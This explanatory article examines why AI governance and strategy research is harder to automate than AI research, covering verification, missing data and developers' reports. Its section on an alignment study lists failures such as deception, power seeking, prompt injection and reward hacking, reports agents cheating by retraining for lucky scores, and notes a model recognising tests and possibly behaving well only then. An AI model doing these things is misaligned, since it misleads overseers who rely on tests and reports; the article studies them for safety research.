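# Why governance and strategy questions resist automation by AI research agents

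## What governance research is, and what it takes to check an answer

AI governance research is the study of which laws, standards, institutions and agreements should apply to artificial intelligence (AI), and what effects they would have. The related field of strategy research covers what a government, company or other actor should aim for, and in what order, when the future is uncertain and others will respond. Both consist largely of reading, argument and writing, and both deal with a technology whose own development is becoming automated. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them and are on track to do most AI research and development (R&D) within a few years. The intelligence explosion in the title is a period in which AI does AI research and progress speeds up sharply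 as a result.

People disagree about whether AI will speed up governance work at anything like the same rate, and much of the disagreement is about checks. A check is any procedure that distinguishes a good answer from a bad one, such as running a test suite, scoring the answer on a benchmark, observing the outcome or asking an expert. A programmer can check a program by running it, but a ministry has no comparable way to check whether a treaty will hold.

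### What governance and strategy researchers produce

*Governance of artificial intelligence*, Effective Thesis' guide for students looking for a research topic, defines AI governance broadly, to include "norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions", and not only those of governments. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, divides the work into research that clarifies the problem, research that identifies options for governing it, and prescriptive research that sets priorities and makes concrete proposals. Maas notes that the proposals rest on particular views of the problem and the options. A mistake about either therefore carries over into the recommendation.

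Governance research often produces legal analysis. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of papers on AI agents, lists an article that compares liability for AI with the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' acts, and another on how to design agents that obey human laws. Governance research also produces forecasts, which are conditional. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out a full agenda for better forecasting but acknowledges that its priorities cannot all matter at once, because which ones matter depends on which assumptions about AI are correct.

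Policy designs also recommend action. One example is *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in the United States. Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 468*, counts 23 ideas in it across seven categories and describes them as "low-regret". That label is demanding, because a low-regret policy is one that an actor would be glad of in many possible futures, only one of which will happen. In the same design, the Institute also forecasts other people's behaviour, warning that a political backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

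Lists of priorities help other researchers choose what to study. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed about 400 technical and institutional questions, and said that many were still a step or two short of a well-scoped project. Funders publish such lists too. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, includes legal frameworks and "strategic analysis and threat modeling" among the subjects it has in mind for AI governance work.

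### What a research agent does

A research agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out research tasks over many steps with tools such as code, search and documents. Someone gives the system a goal, and the model picks an action, such as a search or a short program. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next action, and this repeats until there is a finished product.

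In AI research, an agent may produce an entire paper. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that turns a research direction into a complete manuscript. Experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 of its papers and found some strong, although their ratings were markedly stricter than an automated reviewer's. Within AI companies, AI does more piecemeal work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, cites a small study that divides AI R&D into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. AI appeared to help most with the engineering in the middle of that list, above all with writing code.

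The same loop works on policy documents. An analyst writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Among the Agents* (2026) reported automating the gathering and analysis of all proposed state AI legislation in the United States, but added that this was no substitute for reading a bill before writing about it. Checking the agent's work still required a person to read the text.

### The two uses of a check

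Developers use a check first to train a model. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs receive scores and training strengthens the better-scoring behaviour. In outline:

1. Developers assemble tasks and attach a check to each. They call such a package an environment.
2. The model attempts each task many times. The attempts differ, because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
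3. The check scores every attempt.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Then the cycle starts again.

When a check takes few resources, this cycle can run a huge number of times, and AI tools can now also help build the environments. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have written himself. But training reinforces any behavior that scores well, even when the score is undeserved. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark on which agents try to improve on published AI research, therefore includes an inspection agent that looks for common ways of cheating. Its developers do not claim that it catches all of them.

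The second use of the check comes after training, when someone asks the finished model a question. The model produces many candidate answers, the check removes the failures and ranks the rest, and the user sees only the best. Cook (2024) observes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable AI system is acceptable if verifying a solution is far easier than generating one.

A perfect check can turn a model that is usually wrong into a dependable source. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one correct answer in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 95% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 300. With a perfect check, the user can pick out a correct answer whenever there is one. Without a check, the user has 300 answers, about three of them right, and cannot tell which. If the check passes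 every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, about 18 answers remain, and about 15 of those are wrong.

Several well-known systems work this way. In Google's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, language models write programs to search for new results, and a machine rejects the invalid programs and scores the rest, as *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) explains. The same paper mentions ALE-Agent, which kept improving its entry against a score that a computer could calculate and finished 21st among more than 1,000 participants in a live programming contest.

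Kim's personal blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that can be checked directly, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems where only a set of related questions has known answers. The related questions are enough for training, but they don't help a user choose among answers to the unanswered question. For that, the user has to rely on transfer, which is when skill a model learned on its training tasks carries over to tasks it was not trained on.

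Governance questions mostly fall on the second side of Kim's line. Past policies have some ground truth, meaning a correct answer or actual outcome to score an output against, but a decision that a government faces this year has none yet. Even the historical cases are flawed tests because of leakage, which means the outcome may be in the model's training data, so the model may be recalling it when it appears to predict it.

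### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei named the link between checking and training "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from the fact that checking an answer can take far more or far less work than finding it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general.

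Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, and that the two rise in proportion. It adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task easy to verify:

- **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed.** Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
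- **Scale.** One can check many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise.** The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Graded score.** The check can rank many solutions to one problem, where a bare pass or fail could not.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, meets all five conditions. People can also partly control whether a question meets them. Reading code for errors is slow, but once someone has written a thorough set of test cases, checking any further solution is quick. Work done in advance can thus turn a hard question into a checkable one, meaning that people can check its answers quickly, with little effort and little error.

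The "law" is a rule of thumb. Wei supports it with the history of AI benchmarks. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and AI systems have since solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, so it is better evidence that AI solves checkable tasks than that it fails at the others. The law also concerns training on the task itself, and doesn't address how far a model's skill would transfer from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

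### Two questions against the five conditions

An AI developer may want to know whether a change to the training method lowers a model's error when the amount of compute stays the same. The developer can train one model with the change and one without, using the same amount of compute, and compare how well they predict the data. Toner and colleagues report that some companies instead measure how much less compute a new method needs to reach a fixed level of error.

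A government wants to know whether to tighten export controls on advanced AI chips. These rules restrict foreign sales of the processors developers use to train and run large models.

| Condition | Does this change to the training method lower the model's error at equal compute? | Should export controls on advanced AI chips be tightened? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes. Researchers can fix the measure in advance. | No. The parties want different things and dispute what past rules achieved. |
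| Speed | Partly. A small trial is quick; a full-scale one is not. | No. Effects take months or years to appear. |
| Scale | Yes, as far as the hardware allows. | No. A country tries one policy at a time. |
| Low noise | Mostly. A gain in a small trial may shrink in a large one. | No. Other events move the same outcomes, and rivals conceal what they can. |
| Graded score | Yes. The error is a number. | No. There are several goals and no agreed way to add them up. |

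The question in the left-hand column is not easy to check in every respect. Even a small training run takes longer than Wei's few seconds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic change made a model better among the bottlenecks in AI R&D. The question is also narrow, because it covers the model's error but not whether anyone will find the model more useful.

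The right-hand column draws on Pozniak and Sania (2026), *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*. They discuss AI systems in foreign policy as a whole and name export controls as one of its instruments, so the scores for this question come from applying their broader analysis. Suppose a government tightens export controls and, two years later, the best models in the target country trail further behind. The controls may have worked, or the country's developers may have made poor decisions or be hiding their best systems. To find out, we would need to know how the same two years would have gone under the old rules. Pozniak and Sania describe such counterfactuals as unobservable, and add that states deliberately misrepresent their actions and preferences, which makes the evidence even less reliable.

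Even a perfect record of events would not fill in the last row of the table, because a government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival all at once, and a rule that helps with one can hurt another. Defining success is therefore "partly a political act", as Pozniak and Sania write.

The remaining check is expert opinion, which most governance research relies on today. It has known defects even on technical subjects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) says that peer review at AI conferences is a weak measure of quality and was so well before AI-written submissions arrived. Automated reviewers have a further fault, since rewording a paper without changing its content can shift the scores they give, according to evidence cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

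In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe "fuzzy tasks", in which this problem is acute. These tasks lack clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically unreliable. The paper is about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, but a recommendation on chip exports also fits the description well. A model trained on readers' approval of such recommendations would learn to win approval, and the readers would have little way to tell whether it had learned anything else.

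### Four views of what follows

One view is that automated AI research will outpace automated governance work because AI research has easily computed scores for training and selection, which governance lacks. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) makes this argument about alignment research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same possibility for AI safety. Applying the argument to governance goes beyond what either source claims.

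A second view is that there is a shortage of data as well as checks. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks outside coding, records of practice do not exist and nobody can simulate them. Reed is writing about AI capabilities in general, but if the argument applies to governance, better checks alone would not be enough.

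Another view, opposed to both, is that much of governance research can be checked once it is broken into parts. Pozniak and Sania recommend decomposition, or splitting a large question into smaller ones that people can answer and check separately. They leave it to humans to combine the answers into a judgement on the whole. The export-control question could also be split this way, and agents could start on the checkable parts.

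The remaining view is that AI research is also hard to check. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an online essay, points out that a rising score means little until researchers know whether it was the right score to raise. *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding* (2025) adds that the results showing a research idea's worth are sparse and arrive long after the idea. If this view is right, automated AI research will run into a similar obstacle, and governance may lag behind it by less than the table suggests.

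## The view that automated AI research will outpace automated governance work

The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. Cheap, reliable checks make it possible to train AI systems on a task and to select the best of their attempts.
2. AI research has many such checks.
3. Governance research mostly lacks them.
4. AI developers have commercial reasons to automate AI research before other kinds of research.
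5. AI research will therefore speed up while governance research lags behind.

The conclusion is about relative speed. If AI agents doubled governance researchers' output and multiplied AI researchers' output by ten, governance research would move faster than it does today but still fall further behind AI research.

### Who holds which premise

The premises come from several writers, most of whom were writing about other subjects. The first premise is Wei's verifier's law. Lermen relies on the same idea when he says that known answers and automatically verifiable rewards make a model's capabilities efficient to train.

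Lermen also holds the second premise, and Clark collects much of the evidence for it in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He also argues that most progress in AI comes from a routine loop in which researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. If he is right, much of AI research consists of steps that produce results quickly.

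Clark puts the chance that an AI system can train its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, but only 30% by the end of 2027. He gives the lower figure for 2027 because research also needs some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a major way. He also cautions that one of his examples, writing low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, suits AI unusually well because its rewards are easy to verify. This caveat supports the first premise but weakens the second, since it implies that other parts of AI research are harder to verify.

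The third premise has the least direct support. Lermen defends a version of it for alignment research, where the properties developers want, such as honesty and a lack of interest in power, are hard to define and score. He also points to conceptual questions that capability research does not raise, such as what it means for a system to be aligned. Governance researchers face conceptual questions too when they ask what a law is for. Pozniak and Sania discuss foreign policy, which is closer to governance, but they do not compare its speed with that of AI research.

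Clark instead expects everything AI touches to get a large productivity boost, with slow spots where fast digital work meets the physical world, as in drug trials. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, gives a political example: more intelligence cannot make an election happen before the date a constitution sets. But that limit applies to institutions, not research. Even if research produced excellent advice within a day, a government could take three years to act on it.

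Clark also gives evidence for the fourth premise. He describes hundreds of billions of dollars going to organisations that aim to automate AI R&D, including a start-up that raised $500 million solely for that purpose. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One interviewee gave a financial reason for such spending, guessing that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries.

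The same interviews suggest that access to the best models could also become a problem. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Twelve interviewees mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to keep the models internal, and ten mentioned limited computing power. Ten also mentioned pressure to earn revenue as a reason to sell them. If companies sell the models, a think tank can use the same ones as an AI laboratory, which somewhat weakens the fourth premise.

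The third and fourth premises are independent. Even if answers to governance questions could be checked very well, companies might see no profit in building training tasks around those questions. A philanthropic funder or a government could pay for that work, which would offset the commercial bias. Funding would help less with the third premise, because researchers can't observe what would have happened under a law that nobody passed, however much they spend.

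### Why more attempts do not make up for a weak check

Suppose an agent has a good research idea in 5% of its attempts. If a check can perfectly identify good ideas, 60 attempts give about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Now suppose the check passes 70% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. These are illustrative figures, but they describe a reviewer who is right more often than not. The average results are:

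| Attempts | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.1 | 17.1 | 11% |
| 600 | 21 | 171 | 11% |
| 6,000 | 210 | 1,710 | 11% |

Extra attempts multiply the good and bad ideas equally, so the last column stays the same. Before the check, the odds that an idea is good are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Good ideas pass the check 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, so passing multiplies those odds by 0.70/0.30. That gives odds of 7 to 57, a probability of about 11%.

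The share of accepted ideas that are good would rise if the agent had good ideas more often or if the check got better at telling good ideas from bad ones. For half the accepted ideas to be good, the check would have to pass good ideas at 19 times the rate of bad ones, for instance by passing 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones.

Using the weak check several times helps only to the extent that the reviewers make different mistakes. If four reviewers of this quality made their mistakes independently, and an idea had to satisfy all four, about 61% of the accepted ideas would be good. The four would also reject roughly three quarters of the good ideas, although more attempts could make up for that loss. But four copies of one model, or four experts with the same training, are likely to fall for the same persuasive proposal, and if they always agree, their four verdicts are no more informative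 than one.

Even a weak check saves some labour. An expert who can recognise a good idea by reading it carefully would have to read about 20 unsorted ideas to find one, but only about nine that had passed the check. The saving stays at about half however many ideas the agent produces, and the expert's reading time soon limits the pace. The saving also depends on the expert's careful reading being reliable, which is in doubt for many policy questions.

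When a check gives a graded score, more attempts can make the best result look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods are scored with some random error, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations of that error above the true value. An AI researcher can correct for this by testing the winning method again, but a ministry cannot rerun the same year to retest a policy.

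Random error harms training less than it harms selection. Over many thousands of attempts, good ideas still score higher on average than bad ones, and the model learns from the difference. Systematic errors do more harm, because further training makes the model better at exploiting them.

### What developers report about automating their own research

Anthropic runs one test on every model it releases that comes close to having an ideal check. The model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness tests. The model can change the code, time it and try again. Clark gives the average speed-ups:

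- May 2025, Claude Opus 4: 2.9 times
- November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5: 16.5 times
- February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6: 30 times
- April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview: 52 times

A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it does not represent a speed-up in real training. The rise from one model to the next is better evidence than the figure of 52.

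A second Anthropic experiment, published in April 2026, was more open-ended. Agents had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

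Anthropic also tested judgement in research that had no fixed score. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model acted as judge and could see how each session had ended. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing moments when the human could have done better favoured the models. On another 127 moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge also relied on knowing the outcome, which takes hours to emerge in a coding session but years in policy.

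Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers a much wider range of work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* says that level would require an AI to identify a problem and then develop, test and deploy the solution on its own.

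The method behind the 26% figure limits what it can show. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to grade its use of that product. The threshold also makes change look more sudden than it is, because a task that moves from just below "leads" to just above it counts in full. The index records who did the work but doesn't measure its quality.

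OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also calculated its success rates only for tasks whose true outcome it could determine, so these rates leave out the work that is hardest to check.

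These companies measured themselves, and estimates of the overall effect vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticized another staff survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

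The amount of code produced is also an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase implied at least a doubling of a researcher's output, provided the code was as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

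The newest estimate comes from a METR study that drew on internal information and staff interviews at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but considered that figure very uncertain. Tom's Hardware had noted that Anthropic's June report gave no such breakdown.

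The result is more credible coming from an outside evaluator than from a company's own count, but Anthropic could redact the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index behind its estimate consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The evidence for fast progress in AI research comes disproportionately from these easily verified tasks, where fast progress is expected under the first premise.

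The figures support a moderate version of the second premise. Agents have improved very quickly on tasks with a fixed score, and the company that METR examined seems to be advancing at about twice its former pace. People still choose the problems. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, which covers another company report, says that agents at Anthropic now work six times as many hours as employees. If agents work that much but the pace has only doubled, this suggests that much of their work does little to speed up progress.

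### Safety research that has a score

If automation favoured AI capabilities as such, agents should do poorly at making models safer. An August 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested agents on exactly that kind of work. They chose ten known faults in AI models, for all of which public benchmarks already existed:

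| Alignment failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it has internally marked as false |
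| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source in front of it does not support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Discloses or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal at the expense of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent first read a leaderboard of the results so far and a survey of earlier methods that other agents had compiled. It then proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, so that it could not invent a rationale afterwards. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored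 the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to use.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by a trick. The program tested each method on three to five benchmarks and calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed on each. It then took the geometric mean of the shares (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero instead of the 27% an ordinary average would give. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents.

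Scores rose on all ten failures, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in audits where one AI model improvised scenarios to provoke the failure and an AI judge scored the conversation. But when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The agents needed several different checks, which people had built and validated beforehand.

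To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

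Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest, because it favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers could not see their results and try again, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well, which suggests that agents with a good score to aim at may need little guidance on where to start.

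Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from the 39 attempts. In a final experiment, which was closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

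The study's benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in use, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training. The check on general abilities was loose, since it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have had better ideas than the 28 participants.

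Within those limits, the results suggest that agents' progress on a problem depends on whether their work can be scored. Agents made progress on deception and power seeking, two central problems in AI safety, because tests for versions of them already existed. This narrows Lermen's claim that automation favours capabilities over alignment. He acknowledges that parts of alignment research have benchmarks, and the study shows how much agents can do with them.

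Lermen's worry still applies to the quality of such scores, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. He cites measurements of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity that showed signs of such recognition in 29% of test transcripts, while the model mentioned it in about 1%. Chen and colleagues themselves expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities where failures appear only over days of work, and they say agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure has no benchmark. Failures in a proposal for a new kind of treaty have no benchmark either.

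### The missing figures for governance research

No comparable measure appears to exist for governance research. Anthropic's index covers its own AI R&D. Its figures on computing power come closer to measuring work in the public interest. Raj reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D in a week of July 2026, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. Governance research needs even less, so computing power would be an almost useless measure of it.

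OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' work includes a high-level planning category that resembles strategy research, since it covers deciding what to work on and where to put resources. OpenAI says such planning is still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. This is consistent with the view that agents take over judgement last, but staff may simply prefer to make these decisions themselves. A company's research plan is also narrower than a country's AI policy.

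Part of this gap would be easy to fill. A think tank or a ministry could, as Anthropic did, sample a few thousand tasks from its records, such as literature searches, bill summaries and draft recommendations, and rate how much of each an agent had done. The raters would not need to judge whether the recommendations were right. Repeating the exercise every six months, preferably with outside raters, would show whether agents were taking over governance work at anything like the rate reported for AI research.

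Quality would be much harder to measure. The equivalent of the alignment study would need several independent tests of good policy advice, plus another that the agents never saw. A quiz on existing law could be one of these tests, but the alignment agents' results on single benchmarks suggest that high scores on it would not carry over to advice on a new law. Nobody has measured the gap, so until such tests exist, the claim that governance research is falling behind depends on the third premise.

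## The view that governance lacks the data as well as the check

On a stronger version of the argument, AI agents would learn little about governance even if a foundation paid 100 retired diplomats and regulators to score their policy advice all day. The scoring would give governance research a check, though an expensive one, but the graders would not know how most of the advice would have turned out.

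To learn by practice, an agent needs to know the situation as it looked at the time of each attempt, the choice made, and the consequence. A code repository shows the program before a change, the change itself, and often whether the tests then passed. But the public record of a treaty negotiation usually consists of only the final text and some speeches.

### Why the records are missing

One reason governance lacks data is that history can't be rerun. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Anyone designing a treaty on advanced AI would like to know how much of that restraint the treaty caused. But alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and the fear of attack also held countries back, and researchers can't isolate the treaty's effect by observing the same period without it.

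Outcomes also take years to appear. Suppose a government makes AI developers report serious incidents, and it takes four years to see whether the reports prevent accidents. An analyst who followed such laws one after another would see ten results in a 40-year career, and most of them would concern AI systems that nobody used any more. Following many laws at once would produce more results, but each would still take four years.

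Many of the facts that decide an outcome are private. In talks about inspecting data centres, each government has a limit beyond which it would walk away, and good reason to hide it. If the talks succeed, the published agreement shows the terms but not whether either side would have accepted stricter ones, so an AI model trained on it would not learn what else the negotiators could have got. Money and permission to read government records could help more here than with the other causes. Ministries keep minutes and cables, although each ministry's files contain only its own side's secrets.

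People also react to the analysis. If an influential report recommends extra rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, some developers will stay just below that amount. The older data on how much computing power a dangerous model needs then becomes a worse guide, partly because of the report. A report that persuades companies to fix a weakness may also prevent the accident it predicted, and so look like a false alarm in later data. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes similar problems for business strategists: competitors react, people game the measures, and the biggest decisions produce little feedback.

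As with export controls, people would disagree about which outcomes were successes even if the record were complete. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, both researchers and criminals can use them. Two officials could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether publication was a good idea. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that in a pluralistic society policies on social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". That is too strong for some governance questions, because a ministry can say what it wants and an analyst can then ask which option is most likely to achieve it. Conflicting goals are therefore less of a problem in strategy research for one client than in research on behalf of a whole society, but more data will not resolve them in either case.

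### Practice, and text about practice

Reed makes a general version of this argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May 2026. He argues that AI systems that could do all of AI R&D would not soon surpass people at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reed first argues that skill requires practice. AI models have very uneven abilities. They could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were far from able to practise law. Reed concludes that models become good at the particular things they practise, rather than building up a general intelligence that improves everything at once. He also points to how developers add skills. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to fix a single failure in a leading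 model. If skills spread easily from one task to another, developers would have less need for such piecemeal work.

Reed argues that for most tasks, the internet offers descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps people took. Training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed's example is the card game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice for it online, and Claude can write persuasively about the game but isn't very good at playing it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Programmers store and share code on GitHub, but there is no equivalent site for negotiating with the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

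Reed also doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. He thinks AI could already speed up the design work, but could not produce a better drone without getting advice from people at the front or seeing its first prototypes crash. He admits that his claim about the companies' data is partly a guess.

Reed says that where there are no relevant examples at all, it would not help if future models needed far fewer of them, as one reply predicts. Even a model that learned a thousand times as much from each example would have nothing to learn from.

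Another reply is that developers could simulate the missing practice. Reed objects that developers without access to the real task can't tell whether success in the simulation means success outside it, a problem that affects even coding benchmarks. He also argues, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people reveal what they want through what they do, so some of the data does not exist until a product reaches the market, and even an extremely intelligent simulator could not supply it.

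Governance questions can depend on preferences that nobody has yet revealed. For example, a developer could build an artificial parliament from decades of speeches and votes and use it to test a bill that would let the government shut down data centres in an emergency. The real members have never voted on anything like that bill, so the simulation's results would be guesses based on their opinions on other matters. Many members would not know their own position until they had heard from lobbyists and voters, or until an emergency had happened.

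Business strategy already has simulators, and the results so far are mixed. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, which the Academy of Management summarises, Allen and McDonald tested language models in a simulation with uncertainty and delayed feedback. The models improved strongly until early 2025, but some later leading models did worse, partly because they favoured established businesses over new opportunities. *Can AI Do Strategy?* points out that the simulation left out politics and real competition between several players.

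Reed considers one more objection, that a model might learn on the job, as a capable new employee does. He answers that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test them on. This step is weaker than the others, because researchers could test learning methods on the many problems they do have, and it's an open question how well the best method would then work on unfamiliar ones.

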